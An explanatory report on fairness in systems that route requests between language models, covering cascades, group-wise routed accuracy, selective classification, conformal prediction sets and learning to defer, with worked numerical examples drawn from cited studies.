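# Fairness and accountability in systems that route users between AI models

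## How routers and cascades work, and how to measure who is served worse

In model routing, software chooses which of several large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers each request. The service looks like a single assistant to its users, but two people who ask the same thing may get answers from models of quite different ability.

Engineers usually judge routing by how much money it saves and how much accuracy it loses, both averaged over all users. These averages don't show which users get less accurate answers. They also don't show whether routing caused the loss or whether the same users would have got worse answers from any of the models.

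### Why providers run several models

Providers route requests between models mainly because of price. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) lists the prices of fourteen models in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $30 per million tokens of output. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, cost $0.20 and $1.20, a twenty-fifth as much. At Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cost five times as much as Claude Sonnet 5. Many requests don't need the more expensive model, so a provider that uses it for everything pays for ability that makes no noticeable difference to those requests.

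Models also fail on different questions, so choosing well among them can give better results than always using the best one. Lee tested all fourteen models twice on 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model got 245 right in both runs, at $7.69 a run. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task and language got 262 right for $3.33. Lee built the table from the same questions used to score it, which inflates the result, but the appeal to a provider is still clear.

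### Four ways to assign a request

A router picks a model before any model has answered, so it must rely mostly on the request itself. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes the usual signals. Some routers estimate difficulty from surface features such as text length, rare words or complex syntax. Others use a small classifier trained on records of which models answered past questions correctly. Either way, the router produces a score and compares it with a threshold to choose a model. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much quality to give up to save money. Microsoft sells a router with three modes, and its documentation describes the Cost mode as "accepting slightly lower quality on complex prompts." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers that its own router is "only optimized for English prompts."

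A cascade lets the weaker model answer first and then checks the answer. FrugalGPT (2023), an early research cascade, tried models in a fixed order until a small scoring model accepted a reply. RouteLLM (2024) is an early router that learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers to predict when a strong model would beat a weak one.

The check on an answer that takes the least compute is the weaker model's own confidence. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where confidence is simple to calculate. The confidence margin is the highest probability that the weaker model gives to any answer letter minus the second highest. If the model gives B a probability of 0.48 and C 0.41, the margin is 0.07 and the question probably goes to the stronger model. If it gives B 0.90 and C 0.05, the margin is 0.85 and the weaker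 model's answer stands. The margin doesn't show whether B is correct, so a question that the weaker model gets wrong with high confidence never reaches the stronger one.

Free text has no short list of options to compare, so cascades for chat or code need other checks. They can use a separate scoring model, prompt the weaker model to verify its own reply, or, for code, run the program against tests. Asking a model to state its confidence works badly. In the experiments that Moslem and Kelleher review, stated confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right.

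The weaker model's run costs money even when the cascade discards its answer. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) calculates the cost of a cascade as the weaker model's price plus the escalation rate (the share of requests that reach the stronger model) times the stronger model's price. If Luna and Sol write answers of the same length, using Sol for every request costs 25 times as much as using Luna. At an escalation rate of 30%, the cascade costs 1 + 0.3 × 25 = 8.5 times as much as Luna alone, while a router that sends the same 30% straight to Sol costs 8.2 times as much. With a price gap that wide, the wasted call adds little to the total cost.

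A cascade's first call to the smaller model adds significantly to the cost when the price gap between the models is narrower or escalation is frequent. *Pre-Inference Routing for Cost-Efficient Document Field Extraction* (2026) compares a router and a cascade on two sets of documents, with the same quality target and escalation signal. The router saved 33% and 39% of the cost, and the cascade saved 21% and 29%. Where 58% of documents needed the larger model, the router was cheaper than even a hypothetical cascade that never escalated a document by mistake. Where only 30% did, the hypothetical cascade was cheaper.

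The remaining two mechanisms don't depend on how difficult a request is. A safety classifier, a small model that flags requests it scores as risky, can trigger a fallback to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, such classifiers check every request to the company's Fable models, and a weaker Opus model answers many of the flagged ones. Rules about plans and usage limits apply regardless of what the request says. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna while higher plans include GPT-6 Sol, and one plan switches subscribers to a lesser model once they use up a weekly allowance. Services combine these mechanisms, so the same person can encounter several of them in one afternoon.

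### How often routers choose badly

Routers choose poorly often enough to make fairness a concern. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routing methods under common conditions, using more than 400,000 test instances from 21 datasets and 33 models. Most methods scored about the same, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares routers with a hypothetical perfect router that always picks the model with the best available answer. The best real configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points short, depending on the benchmark, and half of all the methods were within about a point of the best one.

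Routers make many bad choices, and these need not be random. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), one router built on BERT, an older language model, sent every coding and mathematics request to the strongest model, including those that a simpler model could have handled. It sent jailbreaking attempts, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safety training, to weaker models. Because such a router chooses models by topic, a programmer with a trivial question gets the best model whether or not it helps. If the budget is fixed, someone with a hard question about another topic is then less likely to get that model.

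Sending an easy question to the stronger model wastes the provider's money, while leaving a hard question with the weaker model gives the user a wrong answer. Moslem and Kelleher point out that most of the methods they survey combine both mistakes into one score. A system tuned on that score can give users more wrong answers to save the provider money, without anyone seeing how many errors it accepts for a given saving.

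### Routed accuracy, group by group

A "group" can be any set of users whose requests might meet a different fate: speakers of a dialect or of a language other than English, people on a free plan as against paying customers, or members of a profession, such as biologists whose ordinary work resembles what a safety classifier looks for. For any group, the accuracy of the whole system, whichever model answered, comes from one identity:

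routed accuracy = (share kept by the weaker model × its accuracy on those requests) + (share escalated × the stronger model's accuracy on those requests)

Hossen and colleagues calculate a group's routed accuracy from single requests. Let *s* be 1 if the weaker model gets a request right and 0 if not, let *l* be the same for the stronger model, and let *r* be 1 if the system escalates the request and 0 if not. The outcome is (1 − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *l*. The average outcome over a group is its routed accuracy, and the average of *r* is its escalation rate. They wrote this for a cascade, but the arithmetic also holds for a router, a fallback or a plan rule, since each sends some share of a group's requests to the stronger model.

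Suppose a service has two groups of users, A and B, and escalates 30% of the requests from each. The last row of the table shows what happens to B if the service doubles its escalation rate.

| Group | Escalation rate | Accuracy on kept requests | Accuracy on escalated requests | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 65% | 70% | 66.5% |
| B, with more escalation | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

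For A the sum is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87, and for B it is 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 70 = 66.5. The stronger model scores lower than the weaker model on A's requests (80% versus 90%) because it gets the harder ones.

Both groups have the same access to the stronger model, but B gets far worse answers, and doubling B's access barely helps. If B sends 200 requests and 30% are escalated, the weaker model gets 91 of its 140 right and the stronger model gets 42 of its 60 right, for a total of 133. If 60 more requests are escalated, raising the rate to 60%, the weaker model gets 56 of its 80 right and the stronger model gets 84 of its 120 right, for a total of 140. The weaker model had already answered 35 of those 60 additional requests correctly, and the stronger model answers 42 correctly, so 60 more calls to the expensive model add seven correct answers. Even if the remaining 80 requests were also escalated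 and the stronger model got every one right, B would reach only 82%, compared with A's 87%.

The gain on escalated requests is therefore what matters. Hossen and colleagues define this gain for each request as *l* − *s*. It is 1 when only the stronger model is right, 0 when both models are right or both are wrong, and −1 when only the weaker model is right, which does happen. A group can have a high escalation rate and still gain little if neither model can answer its escalated requests correctly.

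Allocation parity means that every group reaches the stronger model at the same rate. Outcome parity means that every group gets equally accurate answers from the whole system. Hossen and colleagues measure departures from allocation parity by the escalation gap, which is the highest group escalation rate minus the lowest. They measure departures from outcome parity by the accuracy gap, which is the highest group routed accuracy minus the lowest. In the example, the extra escalation for B widens the escalation gap from 0 to 30 points but narrows the accuracy gap from 20.5 to 17.

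People disagree about which of them a provider should aim for. A provider can achieve allocation parity, and anyone with the logs and the group labels can check it without knowing the correct answers. But users want good answers, and B's users would take little comfort in getting their fair 30%. Outcome parity is closer to what they care about. Measuring it requires graded answers, though, and as B's case shows, changing the escalation rate may not be enough to achieve it.

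### Telling routing harm from model bias

We can't tell from B's 66.5% how much of the shortfall comes from the routing without knowing what the same people would have got from a different choice of model. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, sets up that comparison for varieties of English. Each question exists in two versions with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in a dialect or in the English of second-language writers. Model bias is the loss a group suffers whichever model answers, and Koul measures it by giving the same model both versions and comparing its accuracy on each. Routing harm is the loss from being sent to a weaker model. To measure it, Koul keeps the dialect version and compares the accuracy of the model the router picked with that of the model it would have picked for the standard version. That second choice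 is easy to work out because the router in this setup decides from the text alone.

In an invented example, a router sends the standard versions of 100 questions to the stronger model, which gets 80 right, and the dialect versions to the weaker model, which gets 65 right. The stronger model gets 74 right when it answers the dialect versions. The 15-answer gap is the sum of 6 answers lost to model bias (80 against 74) and 9 lost to routing harm (74 against 65). A better router could recover at most the 9, and recovering the other 6 would require a better model.

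The comparison is simpler when routing depends on the user's plan, because the request is the same whoever sends it. Any accuracy a free user loses by getting the weaker model is routing harm under this definition. The measurement does not settle whether that harm is unjust. Most people would not call it unjust that paying customers get more, but the same loss because of a user's dialect looks quite different.

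A difference of one percentage point between two groups of a few hundred questions each could come just from running the test again. Lee ran all fourteen models twice on the same questions with the same settings, and 5.37% of the 4,116 results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. One model's total moved from 249 to 252 out of 294.

### Gaps that nobody chose

A service has a record of each user's plan and can usually detect the language of a message. It rarely has data on whether the writer speaks a dialect at home, learned English at thirty or works in a virology laboratory. So it cannot set a separate escalation rate for such groups, and its ordinary records will not show when one of them gets poor results. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that results combined across all users "can conceal subgroup losses." Lee looked for routing results by language in the main research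 benchmarks and found none, even though some contain multilingual questions.

Moslem and Kelleher explain in their survey's ethical statement how routing can serve some users worse. A system that saves money by preferring smaller models will give its worst answers to the requests those models handle least well. If difficult requests come more often from speakers of underrepresented languages, specialists or people with non-standard writing styles, then cost-saving routing "could quietly introduce quality disparities across user populations" without its builders intending it. They also warn that routers that keep learning from feedback after release can entrench an early bias.

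## Answering only when confident: accuracy and coverage by group

A cascade builds on an older technique called selective classification. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. In a cascade, the selective predictions are the weaker model's answers to the requests it doesn't escalate. If abstention works less well for some groups than for others, those answers have the same problem.

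The more cases a model declines, the more accurate its remaining answers are when averaged over everyone. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect by group and found that average accuracy can rise while the worst-served group falls further behind, or even gets less accurate answers than before.

### Five datasets and a rising threshold

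All five datasets contain a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women, so a model trained to recognize blond hair partly learns to recognize gender and does badly on blond men. In CheXpert-device, the task is to spot fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet.

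| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading feature | Smallest group in training | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photos | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
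| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other support device | 5,467 cases of fluid without a device among 112,100 | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a Christian identity | 2,446 toxic comments with such a mention among 269,038 | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | Words such as "never" and "nobody" | 1,521 pairs among 206,175 | Rises slowly |

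Jones and colleagues trained standard image and text models of the time to minimize average error. For a two-way choice, they define confidence as ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives its own answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and 0.88 gives about 1. The model is not given the group a case belongs to, and the same confidence threshold applies to everyone. Raising that threshold traces an accuracy-coverage curve for each group.

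Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA the worst group's accuracy fell, because within that group the model was wrong more often when it was more confident. On MultiNLI accuracy rose for every group. When the model answered half the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. A different measure of confidence, based on how much the model's probabilities vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave similar curves.

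To judge how much of this a neutral method would produce anyway, the paper compares each classifier with two hypothetical ones. The group-agnostic reference gives as many right and wrong answers at each threshold as the real classifier, but draws them at random from all the right and wrong answers available, regardless of group. The "Robin Hood" reference keeps the same totals but assigns right answers to the worst group first and wrong answers to the best group first, which closes the gap as fast as those totals allow. Neither can be used in practice, because both require knowing the correct answers in advance. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than even the group-agnostic reference did.

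### Why abstaining more can lower accuracy

The explanation lies in what the paper calls the margin. This is a different quantity from the confidence margin of the last section, which is a gap between two probabilities. Here the margin is the model's confidence with a sign attached: plus if the answer is right, minus if it is wrong. A case with margin 2 is a confident right answer, and one with margin −2 is a confident wrong answer. At threshold τ the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. If *F*(*t*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin below *t*, the group's selective accuracy is

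*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (1 − *F*(τ) + *F*(−τ))

The numerator counts confident right answers, and the denominator adds the confident wrong ones.

Suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean margin is 0.5 for group P and −0.25 for group Q. Without abstention, accuracy is the share of margins above zero, which is 69% for P and 40% for Q. With a threshold of 1, the model answers 30.9% of P's cases correctly and 6.7% wrongly, so P's selective accuracy is 30.9 / (30.9 + 6.7) = 82%. It answers 10.6% of Q's cases correctly and 22.7% wrongly, so Q's selective accuracy is 32%. The gap between the groups grows from 29 percentage points to 50.

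Jones and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a group's margins are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of *F* bends downward up to the mean. Normal distributions have this property, as do some distributions with two peaks. For such a group, raising the threshold always improves accuracy if the group's accuracy starts at 50% or above, and always worsens it if it starts below 50%.

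The proof compares how fast a rising threshold τ removes right and wrong answers. A slight increase removes right answers with margins just above τ and wrong answers with margins just below −τ, and accuracy rises if it removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. At a threshold of 1, P loses wrong answers at a rate of 1.94 per unit of threshold and right answers at 1.14, so its accuracy is rising. For Q the rates are 1.33 and 1.73, so its accuracy is falling. The rate for wrong answers is *f*(−τ) / *F*(−τ), where *f* is the density of the margins and *F* is their cumulative distribution. By symmetry, the rate for right answers is the same ratio evaluated at 2μ − τ, where μ is the mean margin. Left-log-concavity makes this ratio decrease from left to right. Right answers therefore drop out more slowly than wrong ones when μ is positive, because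 2μ − τ is then to the right of −τ, and faster when μ is negative. The proof handles thresholds smaller than |μ| with a short extra step.

CelebA fits the theorem, since its worst group started below 50% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, whose worst groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors in their margins. Accuracy in those groups rose and then fell as the model abstained more. The paper extends the theorem to some skewed distributions but doesn't explain this case.

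A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall further behind, as happened on MultiNLI. The paper proves that if the worst group's margins have the same bell-like shape as everyone else's but are shifted to the left, then at any threshold the group does no better than under the group-agnostic reference. P and Q fit this description. If they are equally large, the group-agnostic reference at threshold 1 would raise accuracy for both, to 72% for P and 44% for Q, whereas the real classifier gives them 82% and 32%.

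### Training for the worst group

If most of the problem comes from unequal accuracy before any abstention, one remedy is to remove that inequality in training. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. This greatly reduced the accuracy gaps at full coverage. With these models, abstaining more improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, about as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The theory didn't guarantee this improvement, because the effect of abstention depends on the whole distribution of margins and group DRO targets only error rates. In practice, though, the groups' margin distributions also became similar.

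Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, but not when the model is in use. These labels are fairly easy to get for photographs of birds, but much harder for a chat service that doesn't know which of its users write in a dialect. A company that rents its weaker model from someone else usually can't retrain it this way.

### What changes when someone else answers

Selective classification measures accuracy only on the cases the model answers. A cascade sends the remaining cases to a stronger model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes a large difference for groups P and Q. Suppose the stronger model gets 80% of the escalated cases right in both groups.

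| Threshold | Share the weaker model keeps (P, Q) | Selective accuracy (P, Q) | Gap in points | Routed accuracy (P, Q) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100% | 69%, 40% | 29 | 69%, 40% | 29 |
| 1 | 38%, 33% | 82%, 32% | 50 | 81%, 64% | 17 |
| 2 | 7%, 5% | 91%, 23% | 68 | 81%, 77% | 4 |

Raising the threshold widens the gap in selective accuracy but narrows the gap in routed accuracy. Someone who audited only the weaker model's kept answers would conclude that the system was getting less fair as it escalated more, even though Q's users were getting much better service. The unfairness that remains at threshold 1 comes from the 22.7% of Q's requests that the weaker model answers confidently but wrongly. The stronger model alone would have given both groups 80% accuracy, so Q's 16-point shortfall is routing harm.

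Closing the gap with a threshold of 2 means escalating 93% of P's requests and 95% of Q's, which removes almost all of the saving that justified the cascade. The assumption of an equal 80% also favors the stronger model, which may have weaknesses on Q's requests. A later section describes a cascade tested on real questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu.

### Does the effect survive in newer models?

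Later work on classical prediction found the same effect, but not in every case. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), which covers models that predict a number instead of a category, reports that the minority group's error rose on insurance data as the model abstained more. On crime data, the error tended to fall for both groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods that combine uncertainty with fairness, compares models that may abstain with models that must always answer. Abstaining lowered the overall error, but the best method on five of six fairness measures never abstained.

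The closest test for language models is in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option of a fixed multiple-choice question. Each service sorted 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, in 51 languages, into 59 intentions, such as setting an alarm. A request counted as handled if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognized "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so only the English request counted as handled.

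That example is typical. When a service answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service. gpt-6-luna's coverage was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that cleared the threshold were wrong.

The 2020 classifiers gave confident wrong answers for CelebA's blond men, while the 2026 models on this task often gave Swahili speakers correct answers with low confidence. If a system passes low-confidence requests to a person, Swahili speakers wait longer. In a cascade, they reach the stronger model more often, which costs the provider money and may not harm them at all. It often won't help them either, because gpt-6-luna's answer was correct but fell below the confidence threshold on 32% of all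 Swahili requests, against 22% in English. A provider could achieve allocation parity by lowering the Swahili threshold until both languages escalated equally often, but it would then accept Swahili answers with lower confidence.

Confident errors reappear on harder tasks. On XNLI, which like MultiNLI asks how two sentences relate, Yao and colleagues found error rates of up to 29% (in Urdu) among answers that cleared the 0.9 threshold. *XDecideBench* (2026) shows the same difference between tasks, with thresholds fitted on English data to keep errors at 5%. On XNLI, the error rate among admitted answers rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French, and higher still in languages with little text on the web. On the voice-assistant requests, errors stayed near the target, but the models admitted far fewer answers. The decision model Jev admitted 46.8% in English and 10.8% in Swahili.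 A threshold fitted in one language can therefore admit too many errors or too few answers in another, and a provider can't tell which is happening without graded answers in each language.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can still leave a large coverage gap. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error rate, English coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 points above the average of the other languages. On new data, about half of the fitted thresholds missed the 5% target. Translating the input into English beforehand reduced the average gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, which suggests that much of the abstention comes from processing the input language. English still had higher coverage at the common 5% error target.

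In the worst cases, confidence scores hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, so no threshold works well. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models on translated exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. Because 60% is still better than chance (50%), abstaining does tend to help in these languages, unlike on CelebA, but accuracy improves slowly as the models abstain more.

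If a model's error rate on the questions it answers can be no higher than in English, it can answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. With the same answers, it could answer 50.8% if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. About half of the shortfall from full coverage therefore comes from lower accuracy and half from poor confidence scores. A cascade built on such a model would have to escalate more than nine in ten African-language questions to keep its own answers as reliable as in English.

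Two obvious remedies failed. Grimbly rescaled the confidence scores so that answers given 80% confidence would be correct about 80% of the time. This cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of answerable questions didn't change, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the scores. The second remedy was to use larger models, but in one family, going from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters widened the gap between languages. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

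It is less clear whether the confidence score is worse in the African languages or the questions are harder for the models in those languages. The gap nearly vanishes when the African-language results are compared with only the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy matches, because confidence ranks hard English questions badly too. When the comparison uses questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remains. But the models still answer those questions less accurately in the African languages, so Grimbly declines to choose between the explanations. The distinction makes no difference to a user, who gets the wrong answer with the same confidence either way, but it determines whether an engineer should work on the confidence score or the model.

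### Abstaining under a fairness rule

Another approach keeps the model and changes the rule for abstaining. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, take any classifier that produces scores and adjust its decisions afterward, limiting how often it abstains and how far its predictions may differ between groups. The adjustment needs only data without correct answers, and it can be computed with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. With enough such data, the fairness and abstention limits hold however bad the original classifier is. Accuracy still depends on that classifier, so a group for which its scores are nearly useless gets poor answers even when the fairness limits are met.

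Abstention can also make fairness possible where it otherwise isn't. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), Schreuder and Chzhen showed that some fairness criteria can't always hold if the classifier must decide every case. Building on this, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) presents a classifier that withholds predictions that are uncertain or look unfair, and explains why.

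*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* points out that most such methods check fairness for only a few broad categories and so miss gaps between smaller subgroups. Abstaining when confidence is low affects those subgroups most, as a model is uncertain about them simply because it has seen few examples of them. The paper instead proposes a method that draws on the broader groups containing a small subgroup and abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise traces the disparities to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups. It studies a rule that hides the model's prediction from a human decision-maker whenever the model is too uncertain.

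An institution may also want the disparity, which to an outsider would look like the result of a cautious model. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which institutions use uncertainty estimates to justify "deliberately deferring on individuals they prefer not to serve."

These methods all determine which inputs the model declines but largely ignore who answers them next. Learning to defer, which the next section covers, takes that other decision-maker into account when training the system.

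### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty differently. The model returns a set of possible answers, which is larger when the model is less confident, with a guarantee that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That literature also uses "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the true answer, which this report calls conformal coverage.

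Engineers take some held-out examples with known answers and score how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction on each. They set a threshold so that about 90% of these scores fall at or below it. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. This guarantees that the set contains the true answer about 90% of the time, however poor the model, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones.

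But the 90% is an average. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, also used Waterbirds and CelebA, with more recent image models. In one setting, the sets contained the right answer for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. As in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the cause was applying one threshold to groups with different score distributions. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the held-out data, so the other images almost entirely determined the threshold.

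*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposed the standard remedy, equalized coverage, which sets a separate threshold for each protected group using that group's own examples. Each group's conformal coverage is then at least 90%, and exceeds 90% by no more than 1 / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of held-out examples from that group. The paper tested the method on predictions of how much medical care 15,656 people used, where the answer is a number and the set is an interval. With one threshold for everyone, intervals of equal width contained the truth for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. With separate thresholds, the rates were 90.4% and 90.2%, and the intervals for white people were about 15% wider.

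One objection to those unequal widths is that one group now gets vaguer predictions. Romano and colleagues reply that the vagueness is real and that hiding it would be worse, because a visibly wide interval may prompt somebody to collect better data. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a different standard, equal conformal coverage among people with the same true outcome. It finds this standard generally incompatible with equalized coverage, so a designer has to choose between them.

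In the Waterbirds setting above, Octadion and colleagues raised the worst group's conformal coverage from 51% to 85% by giving each group its own threshold, without changing the model. Retraining the model's last layer on balanced groups reached the same 85% with a single threshold, but the training method hardly mattered once each group had its own threshold. Separate thresholds can raise conformal coverage because a conformal set can always grow until it contains the true label. They can't fix selective classification on a group like CelebA's blond men, where the model's confident answers are its least accurate, so no threshold picks out a reliable subset.

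Setting separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group. Octadion and colleagues also tried guessing the group from the image, and with two of their three scoring rules this usually came within two points of using the true groups. But they advise against guessing wherever someone would store the inferred label or use it "to route individual outcomes", because it assigns a sensitive and sometimes wrong label to a person who never disclosed one. A router that guessed a user's dialect to choose a threshold would be using an inferred label in this way.

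### People who use the sets

When a model gives a set of answers, such as five possible diagnoses, in practice a person often chooses from it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal conformal coverage makes those choices fairer. They recruited 600 people online and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, or naming the emotion in a recorded voice. After 20 practice rounds, each answered 50 questions, which gave 30,000 responses.

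For each task, a quarter of the participants worked unaided. The others saw sets of possible answers built to include the right one about 90% of the time. These sets used one conformal threshold for everyone, a separate conformal threshold for each group, or "average-*k*", a method that fixes the average size of the sets. The groups were the ages of the people in the photographs and the genders of the people in the biographies and recordings. The last column of the table compares how much the sets improved participants' odds of a right answer for the most-helped and least-helped groups, with 1 meaning equal help.

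| Task | Method | Gap between groups in how often sets contain the truth (points) | Gap in average set size | Most-helped vs. least-helped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-*k* | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Per-group thresholds | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Average-*k* | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Per-group thresholds | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
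| Voices | Average-*k* | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Per-group thresholds | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, using a separate threshold for each group brought conformal coverage closest to equal but helped the groups less equally than a single threshold did. With separate thresholds, participants' odds of a right answer rose by 37% on photographs of younger people, on whom the model was already most accurate, and fell by 9% on photographs of older people. Few of the photographs showed older people, so the 9% drop isn't statistically significant by itself, and the consistency across the three tasks is stronger evidence.

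Cresswell and colleagues explain the result by set size. To reach 90% coverage for a group the model is less accurate on, that group's sets must grow, while those for the easier group shrink. People do better with smaller sets, and best with a single answer, so the easier group benefits from both a more accurate model and more useful sets. Across the nine combinations, differences in set size correlated strongly with unequal help, but differences in conformal coverage did not. They therefore recommend equal set sizes, or equal shares of single-answer sets, as the fairness standard.

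The recommendation goes a little further than the evidence. No group of participants received sets deliberately made equal in size, and one of the nine combinations contradicts the pattern. With average-*k* on the biographies, the two genders got sets of nearly the same size, but the help they got was as unequal as with separate thresholds.

Follow-up work mostly supports the case for equal set sizes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, replaced the human participants with a language model and reproduced the earlier finding that separate thresholds help groups less equally than a single threshold does. Over a wider range of data and methods, equal set sizes again went with fairer results, while equal conformal coverage often made results less fair. They favor setting thresholds by cluster of similar answers instead of by group of people, which narrows the gap in set size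 without using anyone's group. Octadion and colleagues suggest using per-group thresholds where somebody has promised a coverage rate, as in an audit or a service contract, and paying attention to set size where a person will act on the set.

A cascade could also use the sets itself, letting the weaker model answer when its set contains one answer and escalating otherwise. Equal conformal coverage then has a different effect from the one Cresswell and colleagues measured. Yao and colleagues built conformal sets separately for each language and found that, with gpt-6-luna, this widened English's lead in single-answer sets. A person gets less help from the longer Swahili list, but a cascade would send the request to the stronger model.

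## Learning when to hand over a decision, with fairness constraints

When a model abstains, someone else has to decide, so whether it should abstain depends on how well they will decide. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model to take this into account, a method they called learning to defer. The model either answers a case or outputs PASS, which sends the case to a decision-maker outside its builders' control, such as a judge, a doctor or another company's software.

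### What a PASS costs

Rejection learning, the older method, charges a fixed price for each PASS. For a single case, let *m* be the model's loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, say), let *r* be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers, and let *c* be the price. The rejection loss is

(1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *c*

Madras and colleagues replace the fixed price with the decision-maker's actual loss on that case, *d*, plus an optional charge *c*′ for the decision-maker's time:

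(1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × (*d* + *c*′)

Rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker has the same loss α on every case, because setting *c*′ = *c* − α then turns the deferral loss into the rejection loss. When the losses count errors and *c*′ is zero, the deferral loss is 1 minus the outcome that Hossen and colleagues average to get routed accuracy, so minimizing the deferral loss maximizes routed accuracy.

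Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects the skin cancer melanoma. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor, but the doctor may do even worse on them. Suppose that in 100 unpigmented cases the model errs 30 times and the doctor 40 times, while in 100 pigmented cases the model errs 10 times and the doctor twice. With a penalty of 0.2 per PASS, rejection learning passes the unpigmented cases, where the model's expected loss is 0.3, and keeps the pigmented ones, where it is 0.1. This results in 40 + 10 = 50 errors. Learning to defer keeps the unpigmented cases and passes the pigmented ones, which results in 30 + 2 = 32 errors.

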